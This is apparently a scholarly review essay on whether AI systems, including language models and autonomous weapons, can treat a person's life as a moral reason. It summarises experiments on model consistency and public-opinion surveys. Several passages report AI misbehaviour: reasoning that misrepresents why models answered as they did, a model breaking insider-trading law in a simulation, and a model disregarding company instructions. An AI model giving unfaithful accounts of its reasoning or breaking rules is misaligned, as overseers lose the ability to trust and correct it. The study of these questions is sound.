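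Kasat and colleagues cite two earlier studies that give better evidence that a model's written reasons can differ from the reasons behind its choices. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' step-by-step explanations could misrepresent what had caused their answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same in newer models trained to reason at length before answering. People also give mistaken accounts of why they acted, and Grant's may have changed over twenty years. But a weapon's log entry that reads "considered the value of the target's life" does not prove that this consideration could have stopped the attack. To find that out, one has to change the consideration and see whether the choice changes.

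### The same choice in different words

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models, each acting as a software agent that had to take or decline one action. In one scenario, the agent monitors a factory where chemicals are leaking. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, the agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks a direct question about data policies, and the agent has been told to point people to a web page where possible.

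The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same facts, and at five levels of seriousness. The leak, for instance, ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. They also wrote versions in which everyone concerned, including whoever had authority, favoured the same option. Each model made 10,500 decisions in all.

Serious considerations often changed what the models did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96 per cent of the time when it cost almost nothing extra, and 2 per cent of the time when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. Behaviour wavered much as the stakes rose in only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. In the other 22, it moved steadily in one direction or stayed the same. This is about the best evidence in any of these studies that a consideration against harming someone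 can govern a model's actions as well as its prose.

The wording also mattered, sometimes far more than it should have. At the same level of seriousness, rewording changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest such change was more than 50 points.

Because the scenarios were deliberately balanced, either choice was defensible, just as a soldier who is free to shoot or hold fire may go either way. But if a model were exercising that kind of freedom, its choices should vary within each wording, perhaps 40 per cent one way and 60 per cent the other. If it almost always acts under one wording and almost never under another, the wording is determining the choice. The man at the stream is in this kind of balanced case, so his life might depend on whether a template uses the word "strike" or "engage".

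Other studies that Libert and colleagues cite make the example more plausible. In one, models became more likely to take dangerous actions when researchers gave the tools harmless-sounding names, which armies often use. Irrelevant emotional details can also shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, according to work that Zhu and Lazar cite. The setting that controls the randomness of a model's output can matter too. In a simulated insider-trading case, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law 5.3 per cent of the time at the minimum setting and 53.3 per cent at a middling one.

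Libert and colleagues combine four measures into a score from 0 to 1: stability across wordings, steady response to rising stakes, decisiveness, and choosing the option everyone favours when there is one. No model averaged more than 0.75 over the three scenarios, and success in one scenario didn't predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data question. The researchers conclude that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that anyone can align with a set of values. Three scenarios seem like weak support for so broad a claim, but they do show that good behaviour in one case is poor evidence of good behaviour in another.

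A high score isn't evidence of moral reasons either. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the chemical leak, where the highest-scoring models did what the engineer asked no matter how serious the leak was. A weapon that attacked every lawful target, whatever the wording, would also score perfectly on stability, decisiveness and consistency as the stakes rose.

### Ranking one wrong against another

Weighing reasons also requires some consistency between choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate this with an imaginary model choosing among three military targets of equal value. Attacking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking B would damage allied tanks, and attacking C would destroy a religious site. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It might defend each judgement eloquently, but no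 set of weights could produce all three, because the first two imply that A is worse than C.

The experiment used pairs of moral violations instead of targets. Five models had to say which violation in each pair was worse, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer. The violations fell under seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm. With six levels of severity and each pair shown in both orders, there were 12 sets for each model and 60 in total.

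In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers the models favoured fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only 8 passed a stricter test, which required at least 90 per cent of the probability to follow the ranking on every pair. Wasson and colleagues call the structure partial and unstable, but 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, only about 1 set in 400 would fit a single ranking.

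In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the options within each pair changed the ranking or whether there was a ranking at all. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and second from last in the reverse order, and most of the other principles swapped places too. A model that favoured whichever option came first would produce a perfect ranking that reversed when the options were swapped. So some of the consistency in the 36 sets may come from the order of the options rather than from moral considerations.

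Averaging each model's answers across its 12 sets hid all this, because four of the five models then appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For at least three of those four, that ranking matched none of the model's individual sets.

Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason before answering, and models that reason first may be more consistent. People's moral choices also depend to some extent on the order of presentation. If wrongs can be on a par in Ruth Chang's sense, someone forced to choose between them might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A without being confused. But parity wouldn't explain why swapping the order matters so much.

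### Changing the numbers inside

With Rule B, an engineer can change the weight of the man's life and watch what the weapon does. A language model has no single number for this, but Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They recorded the models' internal activity, a long list of numbers at each stage of processing, while the models processed descriptions of different kinds of wrongdoing. To find a pattern associated with care, for example, they subtracted the average activity for other cases from the average for cases about care. They could then add this pattern to a model's activity or subtract it while the model was answering.

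Yu and colleagues found that artificially altering patterns inside the models shifted their moral answers in predictable directions. This goes further than finding that a model contains information about harm, since, as Freire and colleagues point out, a system can contain information without using it. It also makes it hard to argue that moral words are merely added after the answer is settled. But the experiment doesn't show how much these patterns contribute when nobody alters them. Yu and colleagues also measured stated moral judgements, not what an agent does when a commander is waiting for it to fire.

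### A test at the stream

None of these experiments gave a model control of a weapon, even a simulated one. Wasson and colleagues' three targets are only an illustration. The experiments therefore don't show whether a consideration against using force would change what a model did with a weapon as well as what it wrote, though they suggest a way to test this.

If the man's life works as a reason in a model's decisions, removing that reason should change the choice, but rewording the same facts or adding pressure without a new reason should not. Suppose a model controls the weapon above the stream and the military advantage of attacking is low. In half the trials, the target is the man, and the report makes it certain that he is a combatant who hasn't surrendered, so doubts about his status can't explain why the model holds fire. In the other half, the target is an uncrewed vehicle of the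 same military value. The table gives invented results for three models, showing how many times out of 100 each model holds fire for each target.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | man 80, vehicle 10 | man 80, vehicle 78 | man 80, vehicle 10 |
| Same facts, reworded | man 76, vehicle 12 | man 81, vehicle 77 | man 14, vehicle 11 |
| Commander repeats the request | man 72, vehicle 9 | man 79, vehicle 80 | man 6, vehicle 5 |

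All three models spare the man equally often in the original wording, so testing only that wording wouldn't distinguish them. Model Y spares the vehicle too. Perhaps its developer trained it to avoid using weapons at all, which protects the man for reasons unrelated to the value of his life. Model Z spares him only under one wording. Pooling its results would hide this, because its averages, holding fire 33 times on the man and 9 times on the vehicle, look like a moderate regard for life. Only Model X shows the pattern one would expect if the man's life counted.

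Experiments that put a model under pressure from a commander need to separate pressure from reasons, because commanders give both. If the commander explains that the man is carrying orders for an attack, the military advantage of killing him increases, and a pro tanto reason against killing him may be outweighed. A fair test would use pressure that doesn't change the military advantage, such as impatience, flattery or an offer of points.

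Resisting pressure can also be a fault. In the data scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept giving customers specific information even after the company's lawyers said that the documents contained errors and the customer said she would rather read the web page. By then, its reason for holding firm no longer applied. A model that kept holding fire after a better image showed that the "man" was a dummy would make the same mistake.

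### Rule B would pass

With the advantage at 0.5, Rule B always holds fire on the man and attacks the vehicle. Neither rewording nor a commander's arguments can change its choices. Rule B would do better on the test than Model X, so passing the test shows that a consideration controls a choice, but not that the machine takes it as a reason.

A language model that passed would still have done something Rule B can't, because nobody would have put the man's life into a formula for it. Researchers could then test considerations no designer had thought of, such as the man starting to cry. If the model responded sensibly to many of these, in cases unlike anything in its training text, the facsimile explanation would become steadily less plausible. That would be evidence of moral competence, at least in the sense of responding to the considerations that matter.

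Failing the test isn't conclusive either. A soldier might shoot when his sergeant says "target" but hesitate when the sergeant says "that lad down there", and he may well be hesitating for the man's sake. Inconsistent responses make a model unreliable, which is a good reason not to give it a weapon, but they don't prove that it never acts on a moral consideration.

Freire and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's way of describing machines, which suits these results. We can say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen because this helps us predict its next move, without claiming anything about what goes on inside it. Model X "cares" about the man in the same way. Researchers such as Yu and colleagues do look inside the model, and they find a pattern of numbers that affects its answers, but philosophers can still disagree about whether such a pattern amounts to an attitude.

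Behavioural tests reveal even less about experience. A model trained on what people have written about pity could write that it pities the man whether or not it felt anything. In a survey that Freire and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave a 1 per cent chance that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024 and a 25 per cent chance that one would by 2034. The researchers can't have based the difference on a behavioural test, because nobody has one that would settle the matter.

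## Surveys: how people judge killing decisions made by machines

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies on whether people want machines to make life-and-death decisions, and whether their answer depends on how much they believe machines can think and feel. The studies predate today's chatbots, so participants may have imagined a less capable machine than people would now.

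### A colonel and a computer

In the military study, 242 people from the United States and Canada read about an American drone over Baghdad that had spotted a man in a crowded suburb who matched the description of a known terrorist. In one version, a Colonel Jones decided to fire a missile at him, and in the other, a computer system called CompNet made the decision. The strike missed the man and killed four children on their way to school. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for the colonel or the computer to make such decisions, and to what extent each could think (for example, plan and communicate) and feel (pain, happiness and fear).

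| Average rating | Colonel Jones | CompNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable as the decision-maker | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Able to think | 3.62 | 2.63 |
| Able to feel | 3.28 | 1.16 |

The story had described CompNet as totally lacking in compassion, so its low score for feeling is unsurprising. But when Bigman and Gray repeated the study with 243 other people and left that description out, CompNet scored even lower for feeling (1.08), and people still preferred the colonel, by 2.77 to 1.65.

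In the first version, the colonel scored 1.28 points higher on acceptability. According to the statistical analysis, people's beliefs about the capacity to feel accounted for about 0.86 of this difference, and their beliefs about the capacity to think for 0.20. In the repeat, the figures were 0.54 and 0.42 out of 1.12, so mentioning compassion in the first version may have made feeling seem more important.

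This kind of analysis can't show that people object to the machine because they think it feels nothing. Bigman and Gray tested that more directly by having a medical computer speak in a flat voice or an emotional one. The emotional voice raised the computer's rating for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but people found it hardly any more acceptable as a decision-maker. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unsettles people, which may have cancelled out the benefit. The ratings also don't quite address the philosophers' question, since nobody asked participants whether CompNet could treat a person's life as a reason.

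A further study of 485 people added a version in which the missile killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few bystanders. Participants rated both decision-makers higher when the strike succeeded, but they still rated the colonel well above the machine. So the aversion isn't just a reaction to dead children. It could still come partly from concern about mistakes, because one successful strike doesn't show that a machine is reliable.

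### Intentions and outcomes

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave 5,904 people in the United States dozens of scenarios in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. When someone was physically hurt, participants tended to see the machine's action as more harmful and more immoral. They were also more willing to excuse a person than a machine for an accident.

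In general, people judged humans largely by their intentions and machines by the harm they caused. This fits Zając's view that a weapon has no character to assess, so only the outcome can be judged. It also suggests why the racist soldier seems so much worse than a weapon that kills the same people. But Hidalgo and colleagues stress that they are describing how people judge machines, not how people should.

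One experiment that Hidalgo and colleagues discuss is somewhat relevant to holding fire. A runaway mine train will kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the original study, people blamed the man for diverting the train and the robot for not diverting it. If that is how people think, they might admire a soldier who spares an enemy but blame a weapon that does the same, at least if the enemy goes on to kill someone. The evidence is thin, though, because when Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been chance.

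### What the polls ask

For years, campaigners have cited polls by the research company Ipsos. In December 2020 it surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62 per cent opposed using autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported it. Opinion differed widely between countries in a similar poll two years earlier (Ipsos, 2019). In India, for instance, 50 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against. Two-thirds of the opponents in that poll said the weapons would "cross a moral line", according to Amnesty International.

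More recent polls also find opposition, but its extent depends on the question. A Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it. Opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on such weapons.

ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for the advocacy group in March, asked 2,200 American adults whether an AI weapon should ever be allowed to kill someone in war without a human making the final decision. About 57 per cent were against and 29 per cent in favour. But 72 per cent supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force, which is nearly the same policy as banning AI weapons from killing without a human decision. The first question was also slightly confusing because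 it was a yes-or-no question with degrees of agreement as the answer options.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The least popular in every country was an AI-controlled defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Even so, only in the United Kingdom did its average rating, 3.89, fall below the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

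So Americans leaned slightly towards accepting the system in one survey, but two months later, in another, most rejected machines that decide to kill. The samples and answer scales differed, but the wording probably mattered too. "Enemy units" could be tanks, and a defence system sounds like it responds to attacks, whereas ARI mentioned taking a human life in its question.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who did were less likely to accept the autonomous system, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted people's answers about four times as strongly. Polls about autonomous weapons therefore seem to partly measure what people think of AI in general.

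### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested whether the aversion to autonomous weapons persists when people see evidence that the machine is more accurate. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander can attack a suspected training camp in a village with a drone that a pilot controls remotely, or with one that chooses its own target. Some respondents also read how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents.

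| Information about mistakes | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7% |
| Both drones equally likely to make them | about 13% |
| Piloted drone somewhat more likely | about 61% |
| Piloted drone much more likely | about 66% |

The last three figures are estimates from the study's odds ratios, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Respondents who answered "neither" still had to pick a drone, so choosing the autonomous one doesn't necessarily mean approving of it.

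Part of the initial aversion seems to come from expecting machines to make more mistakes. Rosendorf and his co-authors gave no figures to 300 other people, who guessed a 55 per cent risk of misidentification for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But this doesn't explain all of the aversion, because most people still chose the pilot when they read that the risks were equal. Unless they didn't believe this, they saw some other advantage in having a person decide, which many of them would give up to protect civilians. That is how one would expect people to treat a pro tanto reason, and it is close to the position of Purves and colleagues.

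*Mind over Metal* reports a related experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about risk shifted opinion in much the same way in all four countries, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from PRC Prague, the institute of two of the researchers. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

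These results may seem to conflict with Bigman and Gray's, in which people disliked the machine even when it succeeded, but one of their medical studies suggests an explanation. When people chose between a doctor and a computer that were both right 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent chose the computer. That share rose to 72 per cent when the computer was right 95 per cent of the time. But when other people rated only the doctor or only the computer, greater accuracy made no significant difference. People seem to give accuracy much more weight when they compare two options directly, as they did with the drones.

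The Boko Haram scenario can't show whether respondents would also accept autonomous weapons to protect their own soldiers, because both drones keep the UN troops out of danger. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) did find that opposition weakened when the weapons were more useful militarily than the alternatives.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter objected to that experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). She argued that it encouraged people to think only about usefulness, and so measured when they would set their moral concerns aside rather than what those concerns were. In a reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz maintained that opposition depends on context. Carpenter's criticism applies less well to the drone experiment, since sparing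 civilians is itself a moral concern. But that experiment also directs attention to one consideration, and it does not address what the insurgents might be owed.

In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish how strongly people see autonomous weapons as a moral issue from whether they object to the weapons themselves or to their effects. Using two American surveys, they find that moral conviction is common, but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Someone can therefore morally oppose autonomous weapons today and, without inconsistency, support them later if they turn out to kill fewer civilians.

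### Mercy in the margins

None of these surveys asks whether a weapon should be able to spare a lawful target, or whether people want soldiers to do so. The most relevant evidence is in the written comments that Rosendorf and his co-authors collected. One respondent preferred a drone under the control of a human who "can make the moral choice not to fire". But the respondent added in the same sentence that the autonomous drone is more likely to kill innocent civilians, and so may have been thinking only of people who aren't lawful targets. Another wrote, "Humans have compassion, computers don't." That compassion could extend to an insurgent, though the respondent didn't say so.

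A survey could directly ask people to choose between soldiers and machines that kill equally few civilians, where the soldiers let 1 in 20 lawful targets go. Some people would choose the soldiers for that reason, and others would choose the machines because they kill more of the enemy. The researchers could then vary whether the spared man was washing at a stream or setting up a mortar. If the preference for soldiers was stronger when he was washing, people would seem to value mercy and not just human control.

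### What public aversion proves

Public opinion may matter in law. The Martens clause, a provision in Additional Protocol I, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners argue that using autonomous weapons against the public's wishes would violate it. Lawyers interpret the clause in different ways, and people's survey answers may not reflect what their consciences dictate.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots as “Evil Means”?*, cites surveys to support his view that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, a category in which people often put poison gas. He admits that the category is puzzling, since it seems that any weapon can be used for good or ill. He also thinks the category would be redundant if it covered only weapons that can't distinguish civilians from combatants or keep harm proportionate, because other rules already forbid indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks.

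Surveys are more relevant to Sparrow's argument than to most moral arguments, because he thinks that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. To know whether wearing red to a funeral is insulting, for example, one has to know what the mourners think. But most pollsters ask whether people support the weapons, not whether they think using them shows contempt. Rosendorf and his co-authors asked a more relevant question in a survey of 1,037 Americans. Although 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a drone pilot to do it, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two. This counts against the claim that people already regard killing by robot as especially degrading.

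Skerker and colleagues reply to Sparrow in a footnote that people must assess the survey data critically before treating it as decisive, though they don't dismiss it as irrelevant. This seems right, since the aversion could reflect an expectation that machines will make more mistakes, or a dislike of AI in general. People have also been horrified by harmless machines. Hidalgo and colleagues mention, for example, that religious scribes in Paris declared printing demonic.

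The same caution applies to the explanation Skerker and colleagues prefer. They suspect that the aversion comes from how soldiers, and perhaps the public, understand soldiering, as a contract that lets enemies kill each other but doesn't extend to machines. They accept that people who believe in such a contract would feel the aversion even if the belief were false. They also say that one of the three doesn't find death by robot more horrifying than death by terrorist.

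Their evidence about soldiers comes from one author's long experience working with the US military, where he found that personnel overwhelmingly accept that conventional enemies have an equal right to fight. This is not a survey or about machines. The surveys above sampled the general public, and Rosendorf and his co-authors warn that people in the military may think quite differently.

Asking soldiers would show what they believe they have agreed to, but not what they have given up, because on this account the permission a soldier gives his enemies comes from his role and not from anything he has expressly said. If 90 per cent of soldiers said they were as willing to face a machine as a human, it would be hard to keep attributing the aversion to how soldiers see their profession. But Skerker and colleagues could still argue that a machine can't hold the permission.

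## Whether better machines, or human instructions, could supply reasons against harm

If soldiers can't give a machine permission to kill them because it isn't a moral agent, perhaps they could give that permission to a machine that is. Philosophers disagree about what it would take to build a machine that is a moral agent, and some think nobody should try. A less ambitious possibility is that the people who send out a weapon may have their own reasons for sparing someone and could put these into its instructions, so that the weapon wouldn't need any reasons itself.

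### What a machine would need

On a functional view, a machine has moral reasons if it reliably detects moral considerations and acts accordingly, whatever goes on inside it. Gudmunsen (2023) defends a view of this kind in *Artificial Moral Agency*. On this account, a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons about as well as an ordinary adult and be responsible for a wide range of actions. It doesn't have to be conscious or able to explain its reasons.

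Carissa Véliz, whom Gudmunsen discusses, thinks that acting for moral reasons requires valuing things, and that valuing things requires feeling. She uses the philosophers' example of a zombie, a being physically identical to a human but without conscious experience. A zombie soldier would spare the man at the stream whenever a human soldier would, and would give the same explanation, but on Véliz's view he wouldn't be acting for a moral reason.

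Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, suspects that many objections to autonomous weapons depend on the machine's inability to feel the weight of its decision. He imagines a weapon that thinks hard about how to preserve human life and rarely kills, and he expects critics to object even to this weapon for that reason. He compares using it to a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a concert. The pianist may feel slighted even if the critic does an honest job, but might also be glad of a well-read reviewer. Haiden concludes that the usual arguments don't show that killing by a machine must violate anyone's dignity.

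Others think that a machine would need a life of its own to have reasons not to harm. Skerker and colleagues emphasise personal projects and mortality. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) is otherwise optimistic about machines but thinks that parts of morality are open only to beings that set themselves goals and care about reaching them. Mortality seems the less plausible requirement. A woman who learned that she would never die would still understand why other people mind dying. A being that had always been immortal would find this harder to grasp, but people often understand losses they can't suffer themselves, as a childless doctor understands what it means to lose a child. Having goals is a more plausible requirement, because a being that had never wanted anything would have little idea of what anyone could lose.

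| What a machine needs | What happens as machines improve | Could behaviour show that it had succeeded? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right responses, in new cases as well as familiar ones | It gets gradually closer | Mostly |
| Goals that matter to it | It gets closer only if it acquires lasting goals of its own | It could show lasting goals, but not whether they matter to the machine |
| Experience | It gets no closer, unless experience comes along with the new abilities | No |

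Tests like the one imagined at the stream could settle much of this. But no performance on a test could settle whether something acts for reasons, because a zombie would pass every test that a human passes.

Gudmunsen's main argument against requiring consciousness isn't very convincing. It holds that people competently recognise moral agents without knowing whether a non-human is conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. (The argument leaves out other humans because we do seem to know that they are conscious.) But shopkeepers competently recognise money without knowing who printed a particular note, and a perfect forgery still isn't money. People also have little practice in recognising non-human moral agents, so there isn't much competence to explain. Still, if we can't know whether a non-human is conscious, anyone who requires consciousness may have to accept that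 we will never know whether a weapon had a reason to spare someone.

### Copying what people did

Purves and colleagues argued that machines can't exercise moral judgement because nobody can write it down as rules. Gudmunsen answers with an imaginary "Moral Decision Machine". Its designers have recorded hundreds of years of human moral decisions, along with the physical facts of each situation. The machine looks for a past situation that matches the present one in every relevant respect and does what the person did then. It follows no moral rules, yet Gudmunsen thinks it responds to moral reasons as well as people do.

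At the stream, the machine might find a record of a soldier who once let a bather go, but that soldier may only have been saving cartridges, like the sniper in an earlier example. The machine would then copy his restraint even though his reason had nothing to do with the bather's life. The designers could tell it to match the number of cartridges too, but they would first have to decide which facts were relevant, and that takes some of the judgement that the records were supposed to provide. With enough records, the machine might still behave well on average, but this moral performance would be weak evidence of moral competence.

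Gudmunsen has a different reason for thinking the machine isn't a moral agent, which is that it defers to other people. The philosopher Alison Hills describes a woman who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong simply because a trustworthy friend says so. Her belief may be true, but on one explanation of what is wrong with forming it this way, it isn't really her own. Systems that learn from human feedback or human writing plausibly defer in the same way. Gudmunsen also argues that an agent isn't responsible for its actions if they come mainly from its designers' choices, and suggests simulated evolution as a better way to produce artificial moral agents. So on this functional account, no existing machine is a moral agent, and better training of the usual kind probably wouldn't produce one.

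This matters less for the man at the stream than it might seem, because a machine might respond to his life as a reason without being a full moral agent. Similarly, a six-year-old who shares her lunch because her friend is hungry acts for that reason, although nobody would hold her fully responsible for what she does.

### Problems that no program can solve

Some writers think mathematics limits how moral a machine can be. They rely on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the result that no program can solve this problem in every case.

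To see why, suppose that a program H could. We could write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever. If H outputs no, D stops. Now suppose we give D its own text. If D stops, H must have output no, and if D runs forever, H must have output yes. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

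Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turn this into a moral problem. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software that controls a railway switch. She gives the code to a robot guard, which must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it could ever send a train towards workmen. There is one right answer, and the guard has all the information it needs. But Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find that answer for every program she might have written, even if she promises that her software always finishes quickly. In a military version, drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the autopilot's code, and must use deadly force only if the code is malicious.

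The proof is sound, but it has little to do with weighing lives. It shows that the robot can't find out a fact about some software, and that fact would be a defeater. The robot could still give the passengers' lives a great deal of weight while it is unsure. Englert and colleagues leave open whether such cases are rare. The weapon above the stream is observing a man washing and has no program to inspect.

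If the argument ruled out moral agency in machines, it would also threaten to rule it out in people. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about what a human guard could do. If a computer could in principle reproduce everything a human mind does, the same limit applies to people. If it couldn't, the limit might not apply to them, but nobody knows how a person could check every program, and experienced programmers often miss bugs. Gudmunsen sensibly takes it as given that ordinary adults are moral agents. So being unable to check every program can't disqualify a machine unless there is some further difference between it and us.

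Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, does claim that humans and machines differ, because a human operator would always reach a decision and a machine might not. In the paper's example, a drone is on its way to destroy enemy aircraft when civilians gather near the target, apparently as human shields. The drone has to reconsider, but its calculation might never end, in which case it would strike without having decided to. Passamonti argues that no machine checking the drone could guarantee that it will reach a decision, and concludes that machines can't be moral agents if they learned their moral principles from data.

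But Turing's result rules out only a checker that works for every program. It is often easy to prove that a particular program stops. The drone's designers could add a timer that breaks off the attack if the drone has not reached a decision within two seconds. The drone strikes by default only because Passamonti set up the example that way. The argument also fits learned systems poorly, since a typical image classifier does a fixed number of calculations for each picture and then stops, and developers can limit how much text a language model produces. Some human operators freeze or argue with a superior until it is too late, so if moral agents had to be certain to reach a decision in every situation, no human would qualify.

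A timer guarantees that the drone will stop calculating, but not that it will decide well. The mathematics does support a more modest worry, that no general method can determine for every program whether it will behave as it should. Englert and colleagues therefore recommend that manufacturers supply a precise specification and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. It would be easy to prove that Rule B always subtracts something for the target's life, but much harder to prove that a system trained to recognise surrender does so correctly, because someone would first have to define surrender precisely.

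### What success would bring

Zárdai (2023) argues in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* that giving machines capacities very similar to ours would not make it acceptable to build them for war. Without those capacities, a machine can't make moral judgements as we do or answer for its actions, so nobody should let it decide whom to kill. But if a machine had them, it would understand value as we do, and it would be cruel to create such a being only to send it out "to kill and to get killed".

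In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) describes a similar dilemma that includes the army's point of view. A weapon that can act only within its programming is an extension of the people who operate it. A weapon with real autonomy could question everything they told it, including whether their lives matter more than the enemy's. It might conclude that fewer people would die if its side lost. Bellaby thinks this would make it too unreliable to use.

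Soldiers can question everything too, as Bellaby points out, and armies still use them. Orwell didn't have to rethink his whole morality to decide against shooting an enemy soldier whose trousers were falling down. A machine would only need to treat an enemy's life as a pro tanto reason against killing him, which a large enough military advantage would still outweigh. Some commanders might want such a machine, for example if they needed the local population's support. But an army may find a weapon that sometimes refuses lawful orders harder to accept than the kind Holland Michel worried about, which refuses unlawful ones.

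The army's main difficulty may be that machines are copies of each other. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 5 per cent chance of refusing a certain order, about 50 will refuse, and their commander can plan for that. But 1,000 copies of one program are likely to reach the same decision in the same situation. In the extreme case, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them refuse and a 95 per cent chance that none do. The average number of refusals is still 50, but a commander could lose a battle if every weapon held fire at once. Designers could make the copies differ, in which case an enemy's survival would depend on which copy found him, as it now depends on which soldier finds him.

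Building such a machine might be cruel, depending on which account of moral agency is right. If a machine must have experiences to spare a man for his own sake, then a machine that can do so may also be able to suffer. Zárdai assumes that a machine with all the other capacities needed for moral responsibility would be conscious. On a functional view, a machine might respond to moral reasons without feeling anything, and sending it to war might be no crueller than sending a tank. Gudmunsen notes that some philosophers think a moral agent can lack moral status, so that others owe it nothing for its own sake. But an army would want the designers' choices to be the main source of the machine's actions, and on Gudmunsen's account such a machine would not be a moral agent.

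One might answer Zárdai that people also go to war and that a machine could volunteer, but its designers could have made it willing. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom Gudmunsen discusses, compare programming a robot's character to manipulating a person. Few people would count a man as a volunteer if somebody had secretly implanted his wish to fight. A machine free to choose another occupation could give better consent, but then the army might have paid for a weapon that would rather do other work.

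### Acting on someone else's reasons

The second route avoids these problems because it doesn't require the weapon to have any reasons of its own. MacIntosh thinks that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from deploying a soldier or sending a police officer on patrol. In each case, someone gives a task to an agent they won't directly control. Robots have an advantage, because people can take their time writing the rules, check one another's work and consult groups with different views. A robot also doesn't need to master all of morality, just as a police officer doesn't need to know how to be a judge.

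One of MacIntosh's examples is about mercy. A human interviewer rates a convicted person's remorse from one to ten, and a machine gives lighter sentences for higher ratings. MacIntosh suggests that this method, though it sounds crude, may be good enough because law and morality leave a lot of latitude. An army could similarly let a weapon hold fire more readily when a target seemed harmless.

Michael Robillard goes further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), arguing that critics can't coherently describe a weapon that makes real decisions but isn't responsible for them. In his view, either the weapon is an agent and responsible for its actions, or it is a human institution in physical form and responsibility lies with the people behind it. Young prefers autonomous weapons to soldiers who don't always act well, and suggests that a weapon's behaviour may express its commander's reasons.

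This helps with a puzzle about Rule B. Its arithmetic doesn't show whether the 1 stands for the man's life or the price of a missile, but the commander who chose the number knows why she chose it. If the weapon then holds fire at an advantage of 0.5, the man lives because of her reason, whether she chose the 1 because enemy soldiers' lives matter or to save missiles. Purves and colleagues looked for the missing reason in the weapon, when on this view they should have looked for it in the commander.

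### Directives written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a practical version of this idea, an "advance control directive" that would set out what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact, or acting too fast or too slowly for people to follow. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients say which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. Before signing, a commander would work with the system in simulations, slowed down or sped up to a pace that people can follow. She would then be responsible for what the system did or failed to do. Devitt gives the example of an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat it could help.

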